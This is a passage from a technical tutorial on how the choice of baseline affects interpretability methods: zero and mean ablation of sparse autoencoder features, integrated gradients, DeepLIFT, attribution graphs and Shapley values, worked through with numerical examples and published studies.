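−E[zΓ] = −E[z]·E[Γ] − cov(z, Γ)

If r is exactly the mean of z, the steering term cancels the first part and mean ablation leaves only −cov(z, Γ).

Consider a feature that has a value of 10 on one token in ten and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 1. The slope is 0.2 where the feature is active and 0.3 where it is inactive.

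| Tokens | Share | Value | Slope | Change from zero ablation | Change from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10% | 10 | 0.2 | −10 × 0.2 = −2.0 | −9 × 0.2 = −1.8 |
| Silent | 90% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 × 0.3 = +0.3 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.29 | −0.20 | +0.09 |

The feature raises the output wherever it fires, so both zero and mean ablation lower the output on those tokens. Averaged over all tokens, however, mean ablation raises the output, which suggests that the feature lowers it. This reversal comes entirely from the tokens where the feature is inactive, because mean ablation adds the feature there.

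The slope at silent tokens affects the result of mean ablation but not that of zero ablation. If that slope were 0, mean ablation would give −0.18, close to the −0.20 from zero ablation. If it were 0.2, the same as on active tokens, mean ablation would give exactly zero. This holds for any feature with a constant slope, however strongly the model relies on it, because mean ablation lowers the feature's activation on some tokens by the same total amount that it raises it on others. The average signed change under mean ablation is therefore a poor measure of importance. Li and Janson's ablation gap avoids this cancellation, because a change in either direction moves the model further from its original predictions.

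Zero and mean ablation also differ when the feature is rare. If it fires at 10 on one token in 1,000, its mean is 0.01. Mean ablation then subtracts 9.99 from the feature's activation on that token and adds 0.01 on each of the other 999, so the additions also total 9.99.

Zero ablation's −0.20 better describes what a sparse feature does when it fires. Reporting the effect on active tokens alone is better still, and there the two methods differ by only a tenth. For an always-on feature, mean ablation is better. If such a feature averages 10 and has a slope of 0.2, zero ablation gives −2.0 even if the feature has the same value on every token and so does not distinguish one input from another.

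### The two parts measured in four models

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured both parts of the ablation effect on real features. They did so because researchers often find features by how their values correlate with a behaviour, then use those features to change the behaviour, although a correlation need not predict the effect of an intervention.

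The study covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, completing indirect object sentences and adding two numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. A statistical test on 7,063 prompts selected features for each task, and the measurements came from a separate 1,755 prompts. Most of the analysis covers 756 feature-task pairs.

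Guo and colleagues calculated averages within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this step, most of the relationship between a feature and the output would have come from differences between answers and between lengths. They call the two parts of the effect M and C:

M = −E[z]·E[Γ]

C = −cov(z, Γ)

In the example above, M is −0.29 and C is +0.09. In a real prompt, each is a sum over token positions. Under mean ablation, C stays the same and M becomes (r − E[z])·E[Γ].

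| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: pairs measured | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Zero ablation: C larger than M | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Zero ablation: C reverses the sign of M | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Mean ablation: pairs measured | 25 | 229 | 456 | 23 |
| Mean ablation: C larger than M | 52% | 42% | 39% | 22% |
| Mean ablation: C reverses the sign of M | 20% | 20% | 19% | 13% |

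"Larger" means larger in absolute size. For GPT-2, the share is 52% under both zero ablation and mean ablation, but the zero-ablation figure covers 46 pairs and the mean-ablation figure only 25, so the match doesn't show that the choice between zero and the mean made no difference.

Under mean ablation, C was larger than M in only 22–52% of pairs, because r was not the exact mean of each group. If it had been, only the covariance would have remained, and C would have been larger in every pair. Guo and colleagues replaced each feature with its average over all the task's prompts used for selection, but estimated M and C within smaller groups of the other prompts. Suppose a feature averages 1 over a task and 3 over the prompts whose answer is "Paris". Mean ablation then lowers it by 2 on average in the Paris group, so with an average slope of 0.2, M is −0.4 instead of zero. In a group where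 the feature never fires, mean ablation raises it by 1, so M is +0.2.

A separate average for each group would make M vanish, but replacing a feature with its average over the Paris prompts would still pass some information about Paris to later layers. Researchers who use means must therefore choose between a broad average, which also steers the model, and a narrow one, which preserves some of the information they meant to remove.

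The shares in the table are uncertain because each group had at most eleven prompts, and a noisy estimate of C can exceed M by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, Guo and colleagues could distinguish C from zero under zero ablation in 24 of 46 pairs for GPT-2, but in only 27 of 227 for Gemma-2-2B, 58 of 447 for Gemma-2-9B and 6 of 23 for Llama. Giving every task equal weight also lowers the shares for zero ablation, to 32%, 29%, 34% and 10%.

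Large covariances are nonetheless what we should expect from sparse features. At a single position, the ratio of C to M in absolute size is

|C| / |M| = |corr(z, Γ)| × CV(z) × CV(Γ)

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. For the feature that fires on one token in ten, CV(z) is 3. CV(Γ) is about 0.10 and the correlation is −1, so the ratio is 0.31, which matches 0.09 divided by 0.29. If the feature fired on one token in 100, CV(z) would be about 10. Even modest variation in the slope can then make the covariance matter.

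### The final token

A language model predicts its answer from the final token, so an edit there can affect the answer without passing through any other token. In 67 of the 230 pairs for Gemma-2-2B and 130 of the 457 for Gemma-2-9B, or just under 30%, the selected feature was inactive at the final token, but zero ablation still had a non-negligible estimated effect, which came entirely from earlier tokens. Zero ablation makes no edit at the final token in these cases, while mean ablation sets the feature to its task-wide average there.

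This difference matters for the linear probe that Guo and colleagues used to represent correlation-based discovery. The probe predicts the output from how far the final activation vector extends along a feature's direction. When a feature is inactive at the final token, the probe predicts that zero ablation will have no effect. Including pairs with negligible effects, the probe predicted no effect from the edit in 45% of pairs for Gemma-2-2B and 53% for Gemma-2-9B.

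Mean ablation changes the final token, so the probe makes a prediction, but often in the wrong direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe and the gradient gave clearly opposite signs in 11% of pairs for zero ablation and 29% for mean ablation.

To see which estimates were right, Guo and colleagues zeroed features one at a time and recorded the change in the output. They compared this change with three predictions. The first used the slope on the individual prompt, which captures both M and C. The second used the average slope in the group, which captures only M. The third came from the probe.

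| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, prompt's own slope | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, prompt's own slope | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, group's average slope | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The sign figures cover only ablations that changed the output, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe could score below the 50% expected from guessing because it predicted zero on many prompts. The errors are better evidence, and they favour the gradient in all four models. Using each prompt's own slope also beat using the average slope in every model, so the covariance is real even though many individual estimates are noisy.

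A prediction can get the sign of a change right but its size wrong. Under zero ablation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. For whole sets of features, the gradient also predicted the effects of mean ablation better than the probe did.

A correlation-based ranking can place a feature that has little effect on the output above one that has a larger effect. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that the selection test ranked first hardly changed that probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

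They also prove that two models can agree on every activation vector in a dataset and still respond differently to an edit in a direction along which those vectors never vary. Ordinary runs alone therefore cannot determine the effect of such an edit. Similarly, the slope at silent tokens in the earlier example describes what the model would do if the feature fired where it doesn't, which a record of natural feature values and outputs may not reveal. The gradient gives this slope, but only for small changes around the actual state.

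### What sparse feature circuits used

Marks and colleagues used both zero and mean ablation. When they tested a circuit with mean ablation, they computed a separate mean for each token position. Their prompts followed templates, such as "The athlete that the managers like", so the same position had the same grammatical role each time.

Mean ablation by position does not change a feature that has the same value at a given position in every prompt, just as it does not change the attention head that always outputs 7. The circuit therefore only has to account for how the model distinguishes between prompts. Averaging by position also reduces the steering problem, because a feature that never fires at some position has a mean of zero there.

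For an application called SHIFT, they used zeros. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Zero is a sensible choice here because the aim was to remove a signal wherever it occurred. Setting a female-associated feature to its mean would have put a small amount of it in every biography, which would have served no purpose.

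They compared this with ablating 55 neurons, chosen with the help of labels that SHIFT did not use. The neuron version reached only 75.5% on profession and still agreed with gender 73.2% of the time. But it replaced neurons with their means, while the feature versions used zeros. That choice is defensible because neurons lack a feature's natural off value, but part of the advantage of features could come from the different replacement value instead of the different units ablated.

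### Values below zero

Setting a feature to zero is sometimes too weak to produce the effect a researcher wants. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in two small Gemma models. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 for Gemma-2B.

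Their main example was a feature with a maximum value of 10.88 that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They changed it only on tokens where it was active, and recorded the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

| Value given to the feature | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Correct answer, with a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts to move to one wrong answer |
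| −18 to −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 99% |

Farrell and colleagues concluded that zeroing features is ineffective and that negative values are necessary, but their evidence about zero comes mainly from this one feature and this one question. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that zeroing selected features lowered accuracy on tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, each time by more than the average for random features with similar frequency and strength. That study zeroed several features together, however, so zeroing the biology feature alone may have had little effect because other features carried the same information.

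Setting a feature to a large negative value also differs from removing it, because it makes a large edit even where the feature hardly fires. On a token where the feature is at 10.88, zero ablation moves the activation vector by 10.88 units, while setting the feature to −20 moves it by 30.88. On a token where the feature is at 1, the distances are 1 and 21.

The model's answer also suggests that the edit inserted misleading information, because the model became almost certain of a wrong option. If it had only lost the relevant knowledge, it should have become unsure, perhaps giving each of the four options about 25%. The model failed in 19 of the 24 orders of the options, but guessing would fail in about 18, so this figure doesn't show whether the knowledge was lost or replaced. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge and replacing it with something false, and say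 it isn't clear which is preferable.

They also tested whether the feature's direction mattered. Whenever one of the original features fired, they gave a large negative value to a random feature instead. In Gemma-2-2B this suppressed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text, so the directions seemed to matter. In the older Gemma-2B, which the bat example comes from, random directions worked just as well. The features in that model may have served mainly to detect the topic, and almost any large change to the activations would then have disrupted the answer. But when Farrell and colleagues suppressed other features that were active on the bat question, only biology-related ones changed answers with few side effects, which is some evidence that the biology features mattered.

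A simpler reason to set a feature to a moderately negative value is that the SAE may understate how active the feature is. In the ReLU version of the small dictionary, the SAE understates "right", so zero ablation moves Q = (5, 4) only to (4.5, 4). Setting the feature to −0.5 would move Q to (4, 4), level with the centre. This correction is no larger than the understatement, so it can hardly explain why the biology feature needed −18.

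Lowering the value further, to −2, moves Q across the centre to (2.5, 4), where the dictionary would give "left" a value of 1. Zhu and colleagues say that negative values in ordinary SAEs are usually read as suppressing the concept. That reading is safe only if nothing meaningful lies in the opposite direction. The encoder never produces a negative value, so its training data don't show what one would mean.

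Researchers also have to decide how the replacement should depend on the original value. A fixed value of −20 moves a token at 0.1 by 20.1 units and a token at 10 by 30. Multiplying by −2 gives the same result for the token at 10 but moves the token at 0.1 by only 0.3. *ESSI* multiplies the original value, using a multiplier that grows with the feature's average value on images of the concept. A multiplier of zero gives zero ablation, and a negative one reverses the value's sign. In either case, patches where the feature is zero stay unchanged.

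Farrell and colleagues tried both approaches and preferred the fixed value, which suppressed a similar amount of knowledge with fewer side effects. But a fixed value makes false alarms more harmful, because even the weakest activation triggers the full edit, so *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* raises the threshold first. In another version of its method, activity in any selected feature sets a separate feature, associated with refusal, to a negative value. This version uses the selected features only to detect the topic and leaves their own values unchanged.

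## Baselines in gradient attribution

Ablating features one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each, which is slow when a dictionary has millions of features. Computing gradients is faster, because one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature. Researchers developed the main gradient methods to find out which pixels or words a network's decision depended on, and the dispute about baselines began in that work.

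The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by its gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, pointed out that this method has an implicit baseline of zero. In a linear model where an input x has weight w, its credit relative to a baseline r is

w(x − r)

and gradient times input is the case r = 0. If w is 2 and x is 3, the credit is 6 from a baseline of 0 and −4 from a baseline of 5, because it changes sign when r moves past x.

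### Saturation and integrated gradients

In a nonlinear model, the slope also depends on where we measure it. Suppose the output is F(z) = min(z, 1), which rises with z until z reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose also that z is 5 on some input and averages 1.5 over many inputs.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small change in z do? | Gradient at z = 5 | 0 |
| What does z contribute compared with 0? | F(5) − F(0) | 1 |
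| What does z contribute compared with its average? | F(5) − F(1.5) | 0 |

All three answers are correct. The output has levelled off at z = 5, so a small change in z has no effect. It had already levelled off at the average, z = 1.5, so raising z from the average to 5 has no effect either. But the output would be 0 if z were 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the same function to argue against relying on the gradient at the input alone. They proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline r to the input x:

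IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and i indexes one entry of the input. For F(z) = min(z, 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 5, the slope is 1 for the first fifth of the line and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.2, and multiplying it by 5 gives the full credit of 1. In practice, a sum over points on the line, usually 20 to 300 of them, approximates the integral.

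The credits always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(r)

This property is called completeness. It holds because each entry's credit is its share of the change in F along the line, and these shares add up to the total change. It can be used to check whether the sum has enough points, but it doesn't help in choosing a baseline because it holds for all of them.

Changing the baseline for one input can also change the credit given to another. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the input, so it gets the whole credit of 1 and x₂ gets none. If we change only the baseline of x₁, from 0 to 2, x₂ is smaller for the first half of the line. The credit is then 1.5 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₁, which still adds up to 1.

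Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's run on the actual input with its run on a reference input, and needs only one backward pass. For a neuron with a single input, it divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input and uses this ratio in place of the gradient. For F(z) = min(z, 1), the ratio between 0 and 5 is 1/5, so DeepLIFT also gives a credit of 1 (1/5 × 5).

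DeepLIFT never gives credit to constant terms, because they are the same in the actual and reference runs. Suppose a neuron subtracts 10 from its input and then applies ReLU. At an input of 11, its output is 1. Gradient times input assigns 11 to the input and −10 to the constant, while DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns 1 to the input. Just below an input of 10, both methods assign nothing, so the input's credit under gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 when the neuron switches on.

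However, DeepLIFT's result can depend on where a network subtracts a constant. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only the gradients of the whole function.

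Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offer repaired versions. These results concern how to divide credit once a baseline is chosen, so they leave the choice of r open.

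### The shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether an explanation changes when the data's zero point moves but the model's behaviour doesn't. They added a constant m to every input and subtracted w · m from each first-layer neuron's bias, where w is the neuron's weights. The two changes cancel, so every later calculation is the same.

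In the linear example with w = 2 and x = 3, we can subtract 5 from every input and add 10 to the bias. The output is still 6 and the gradient is still 2, but gradient times input falls from 6 to −4.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. In one version the pixels ranged from 0 to 1, and in the other from −1 to 0.

| Method | Explanation after the shift |
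|---|---|
| Gradient alone | Unchanged |
| Gradient times input | Changed |
| Integrated gradients from a zero vector | Changed |
| Integrated gradients from the darkest pixel value | Unchanged |

The last method passed because its baseline moved with the data. It failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, since a baseline with one value for every pixel can't follow such a shift. They then used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would make the cat appear in the explanation of a digit. The cat appeared with gradient times input and with integrated gradients from either baseline, but not with PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary.

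They conclude that many such methods are unreliable, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion about integrated gradients. Zero means black in the first version of the digits and white in the second, so keeping the baseline at zero means comparing the first version with black and the second with white. If the baseline also moves by m, x − r and the explanation stay the same, even when m is a picture of a cat. In the linear example, the baseline becomes −5 and the credit is 2 × (−2 + 5) = 6, as before.

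The test is still valuable because researchers often shift their data for unrelated reasons, such as to give each input an average of zero. If they keep a zero baseline after the shift, they unintentionally change the comparison. A cat in the explanation of a digit is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar error in a language or audio model might not be.

### Baselines for images

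Even with a fixed encoding, it isn't obvious which value represents a missing input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, integrated gradients attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar, even though that level would be fatal.

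When the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines on an image classifier, and each had its own weakness.

| Baseline | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Black, or any other single colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| The valid image farthest from the input | It contains a lot of information about the input |
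| A blurred copy of the input | It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random pixels | Some match the input by chance and get no credit |
| Many training images, with the results averaged | The calculation needs more samples to settle |

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced the pixels with the highest credit in 1,000 images and measured how quickly the score of the correct class fell. Baselines made from random pixels or training images did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones. Such a test may therefore favour explanations that represent missing pixels the same way it does, and they did not name a best baseline.

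*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that even in linear models, the way a test removes inputs favours some attribution methods over others. If the test sets an input x with weight w to zero, the output changes by w times x, so ranking inputs by gradient times input or by integrated gradients is best. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change is w/2 whatever the value of x, so ranking by the gradient alone is best. In a standard image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods also depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

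They argue that a good baseline should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the existing baselines they tested did both well. They propose an image optimised so that every value in the network's second-to-last layer is zero, which improved the trade-off. This approach assumes that zero in that layer means absence, so the origin is still a choice, now made inside the network instead of in the pixels.

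### Choosing, averaging or reporting

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline by asking what you want to measure differences against. For digits they used the black background. For DNA sequences they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that carries no signal and gives a near-zero output. For text they used a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

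In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables. They used the system's equations to calculate the correct explanations separately for gradients, for methods with an implicit baseline and for methods where the user chooses the baseline. These reference explanations differed, so methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, which supports matching the method to the question. The researchers had also rescaled the data to have an average of zero, so an implicit baseline of zero represents the average state of the system in that network.

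Averaging credits over many baselines avoids relying on a single one, but it changes what the credits measure. They then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains. Using the average of the baselines as a single baseline can give a different result. For F(z) = min(z, 1) at z = 5, baselines of 0 and 3 give credits of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the average baseline, 1.5, gives a credit of 0.

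Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which baselines to use. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that averaging over training images often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. One likely reason is that the input's background differs from those of most training images, and any difference that affects the output receives credit.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The baseline is one of five choices in their scheme; another is the path from the baseline to the input. A study should at least report its baseline, because without it a reader can't tell what a positive or negative credit means. Reporting a baseline doesn't make it suitable, however, and it is better to choose one based on the research question.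 Averaging makes sense when the question is how an input differs from a typical one.

### From pixels to dictionary features

Attribution patching applies the same idea inside a network. Marks and colleagues, for example, compute first-order estimates using a contrasting prompt or zero as the baseline.

Saturation affects these estimates too. Suppose the output depends on a feature as min(z, 1), and the feature has a value of 5 on one prompt and 0 on the other. Replacing 5 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 5 predicts no change. Replacing 0 with 5 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 5. Integrated gradients between the two values gives the correct change in both directions. Marks and colleagues therefore also use a version of the estimate that averages the gradient over several intermediate points.

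If only one feature changes, integrated gradients gives exactly the effect of replacing its value, which an ordinary ablation measures in a single run. The method saves time only when many features move from their baselines together. Each feature's credit can then depend on the other features' baselines, as in the example with min(x₁, x₂).

Guo and colleagues define an attribution as the first-order effect of a specified edit, so zero ablation, mean ablation and steering each have their own attribution. Steering by a fixed amount needs no baseline, because the edit is the same whatever the feature's current value. This definition makes explicit which edit an attribution describes, but a first-order estimate can still miss a large effect. In the saturated example, the estimate at z = 5 is zero for every edit.

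Comparisons of baselines for internal components, like those for images, can favor the baseline that the test itself uses. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, values from matched prompts scored best, but the test used those same values. Picard and colleagues' proof for linear models suggests why we should expect this result, and why a baseline's score on such a test is weak evidence that it is the right one.

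### Silent features in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. They use a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the output of an MLP layer from its input. They also hold two things at their values on the prompt: how much each token attends to the others, and the scaling factors in normalization. Each feature's score, before its threshold, then depends linearly on the values of earlier features. An edge of the graph is the earlier feature's value multiplied by the weight connecting the two:

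A = a × w

This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero. Saturation no longer distorts the estimate, but only within this simplified copy of the model, where the relation is linear. To check the graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation.

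A silent feature has a value of zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero and it doesn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues list this as a limitation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are silent.

Using another prompt as the baseline, instead of zero, would reveal suppressed features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a value of 0 on a prompt about Michael Jordan and 4 on one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, and each unit lowers the score of a confident answer by 0.5. Compared with zero, the feature contributes nothing to the answer about Jordan. Compared with the Batkin prompt, it contributes (0 − 4) × (−0.5) = 2, because it is inactive on the Jordan prompt and so doesn't lower the score.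 Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing such pairs of prompts. The calculation is only approximate in a real model, since attention can differ between the prompts and change the weights.

Zero can mean different things within one graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same rule for features, but its graphs also have edges from input token vectors and reconstruction errors. A feature at zero is inactive, and a reconstruction error of zero means the transcoder's output was exact. For an input token, zero is a vector of zeros, which need not correspond to any token, so a large edge from an input token is harder to interpret than an equally large edge from a feature.

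*DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for a diffusion model, gathers constant terms into an "effective bias" for each target feature. The edges into that feature then add up to its score minus this bias. This is the summation property again, with the effective bias as the feature's score when every source is zero.

### Whether a moved centre fails the shift test

The constant matters for dictionaries because it depends on the choice of centre. Take the small dictionary of right, left and up in its JumpReLU form, with a threshold of 0.5 and no encoder biases. Suppose the output is 4 times the first coordinate of the activation vector, so the output at P = (3, 4) is 12.

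| Centre | Horizontal feature active at P | Its credit | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | "Left", at 1 | −4 | 16 | 12 |
| (0, 0) | "Right", at 3 | +12 | 0 | 12 |

With the first centre, "left" lowers the output by 4, from 16 at the centre to 12. With the second, "right" raises it by 12, from 0 at the centre to 12. Both accounts are correct, but someone who saw only the credits could easily think they contradicted each other about the model.

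Kindermans and colleagues compared explanations of two equivalent models in terms of the same pixels. Here the model stays the same and the two dictionaries give different features, so this isn't quite a failure of their test. The proper equivalent is to shift every activation vector by m, adjust the later layers to compensate, and move the centre by m too. If m is (−5, 0), P becomes (−2, 4) and the centre moves from (4, 3) to (−1, 3). "Left" still has a value of 1 and a credit of −4, but multiplying the gradient by the raw first coordinate gives 12 before the shift and −8 after it.

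Gradient times feature value therefore passes the test for any shift, as long as the centre moves with the data. Folding the centre into the encoder biases doesn't change the credits either, because the feature values and directions stay the same. But both dictionaries in the table pass the test, so we can't use it to choose a centre. It rules out only explanations that depend on the numerical zero of the activation vectors.

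Comparing P with a second input removes the constant. Going from P to Q = (5, 4) raises the output by 8. With the centre at (4, 3), half of the rise comes from "left" switching off and half from "right" switching on. With the centre at (0, 0), all of it comes from "right" increasing from 3 to 5. The total no longer depends on the centre, but each feature's share of it still does.

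## Shapley values and the features left out

The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing a change in output among several features that move away from their baselines together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide winnings among the players in a game. Applying it to a model requires a reference point, because someone must first decide what the model outputs when some of its features are missing. Once that is decided, the Shapley value is provably the only rule with certain reasonable properties. This uniqueness can make its results look free of arbitrary choices, even though they depend on the reference point.

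### The rule and its axioms

Suppose that d players can work together in any combination. A coalition is a subset S of the players, and v(S) is what it earns, with v equal to zero for the empty coalition. If the players join one at a time, each adds something to what the earlier ones earned. The amount usually depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Player i's share is

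φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions that don't contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the coalition S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what all the players earn together |
| Symmetry | Two players who add the same to every coalition get the same share |
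| Dummy | A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing |
| Additivity | If two games are added together, each player's shares add up too |

Sarpong and Commey present the argument that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In some games, a group of players earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to split the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines the shares in all of them.

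Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a model has to be turned into a game before Shapley values can be computed for it. The model needs a value for every input, so v(S), the game's value for a subset S of the features, is undefined until someone chooses what replaces the features outside S. The Shapley axioms don't determine that choice, because they hold for the v that any replacement produces.

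### A product from two baselines

The simplest replacement is a single baseline. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂ and we want to explain its output of 6 at (2, 3).

| Inputs present | Output from baseline (0, 0) | Output from baseline (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 4 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 8 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| **Credit of x₁** | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Credit of x₂** | 3 | −1.5 |

From (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets half of the 6, or 3. From (1, 4), x₁ adds 4 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, for an average credit of 3.5. x₂ falls from 4 to 3, which lowers the output by 1 if it changes first and by 2 if it changes second, for an average credit of −1.5. The two credits add up to 2, the rise in output from 4 to 6.

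The general formula for a baseline (b₁, b₂) is

φ₁ = ½(x₁ − b₁)b₂ + ½(x₁ − b₁)x₂ = ½(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)

In half of the orders, x₁ changes while x₂ is still at its baseline, so each unit of x₁ adds b₂ to the output. In the other half, x₂ has already reached its actual value, so each unit adds x₂. The baseline of one input therefore affects the credit of the other. With b₁ at 0, raising b₂ from 0 to 4 raises the credit of x₁ from 3 to 7, although x₁ and b₁ stay the same. This happens only because the inputs interact. In a model that outputs 2x₁ + x₂, the credit of x₁ is 2(x₁ − b₁) whatever the value of b₂.

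Integrated gradients gives the same credits as the Shapley value for this product, but not for every function. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

### Other ways to be absent

v(S) can also be the model's average output when the absent inputs take values from a collection of examples, called the background data, rather than from one baseline. Chen and colleagues call the results marginal Shapley values. These values equal the average of the credits computed with each example as the baseline. If the background consists of (0, 0) and (1, 4), the credits in the product are 3.25 and 0.75. As with integrated gradients, using the average example as a single baseline gives different credits, 3.75 and 1.25.

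A third option is conditional expectation, where v(S) is the average output over cases that match the present inputs. The absent inputs then take values that are plausible given the present ones. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁ and ignores x₂, and the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (2, 3), equally often. The output at (2, 3) is 6 and the average output is 3. Marginal Shapley values credit 3 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while conditional ones credit 1.5 to each, because knowing that x₂ is 3 reveals that x₁ is 2.

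Chen and colleagues describe a real case of this in a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Computing marginal values avoids this but requires running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0. In general, the two kinds of values agree only if the inputs are independent.

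Chen and colleagues recommend marginal Shapley values for learning what a model computes and conditional ones for learning what information it relies on. An ablation is closer to the marginal kind, since it changes a feature without adjusting the others to match. Conditional values would share credit among dictionary features that tend to fire together, even if later layers respond to only one of them.

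### The search for a neutral baseline

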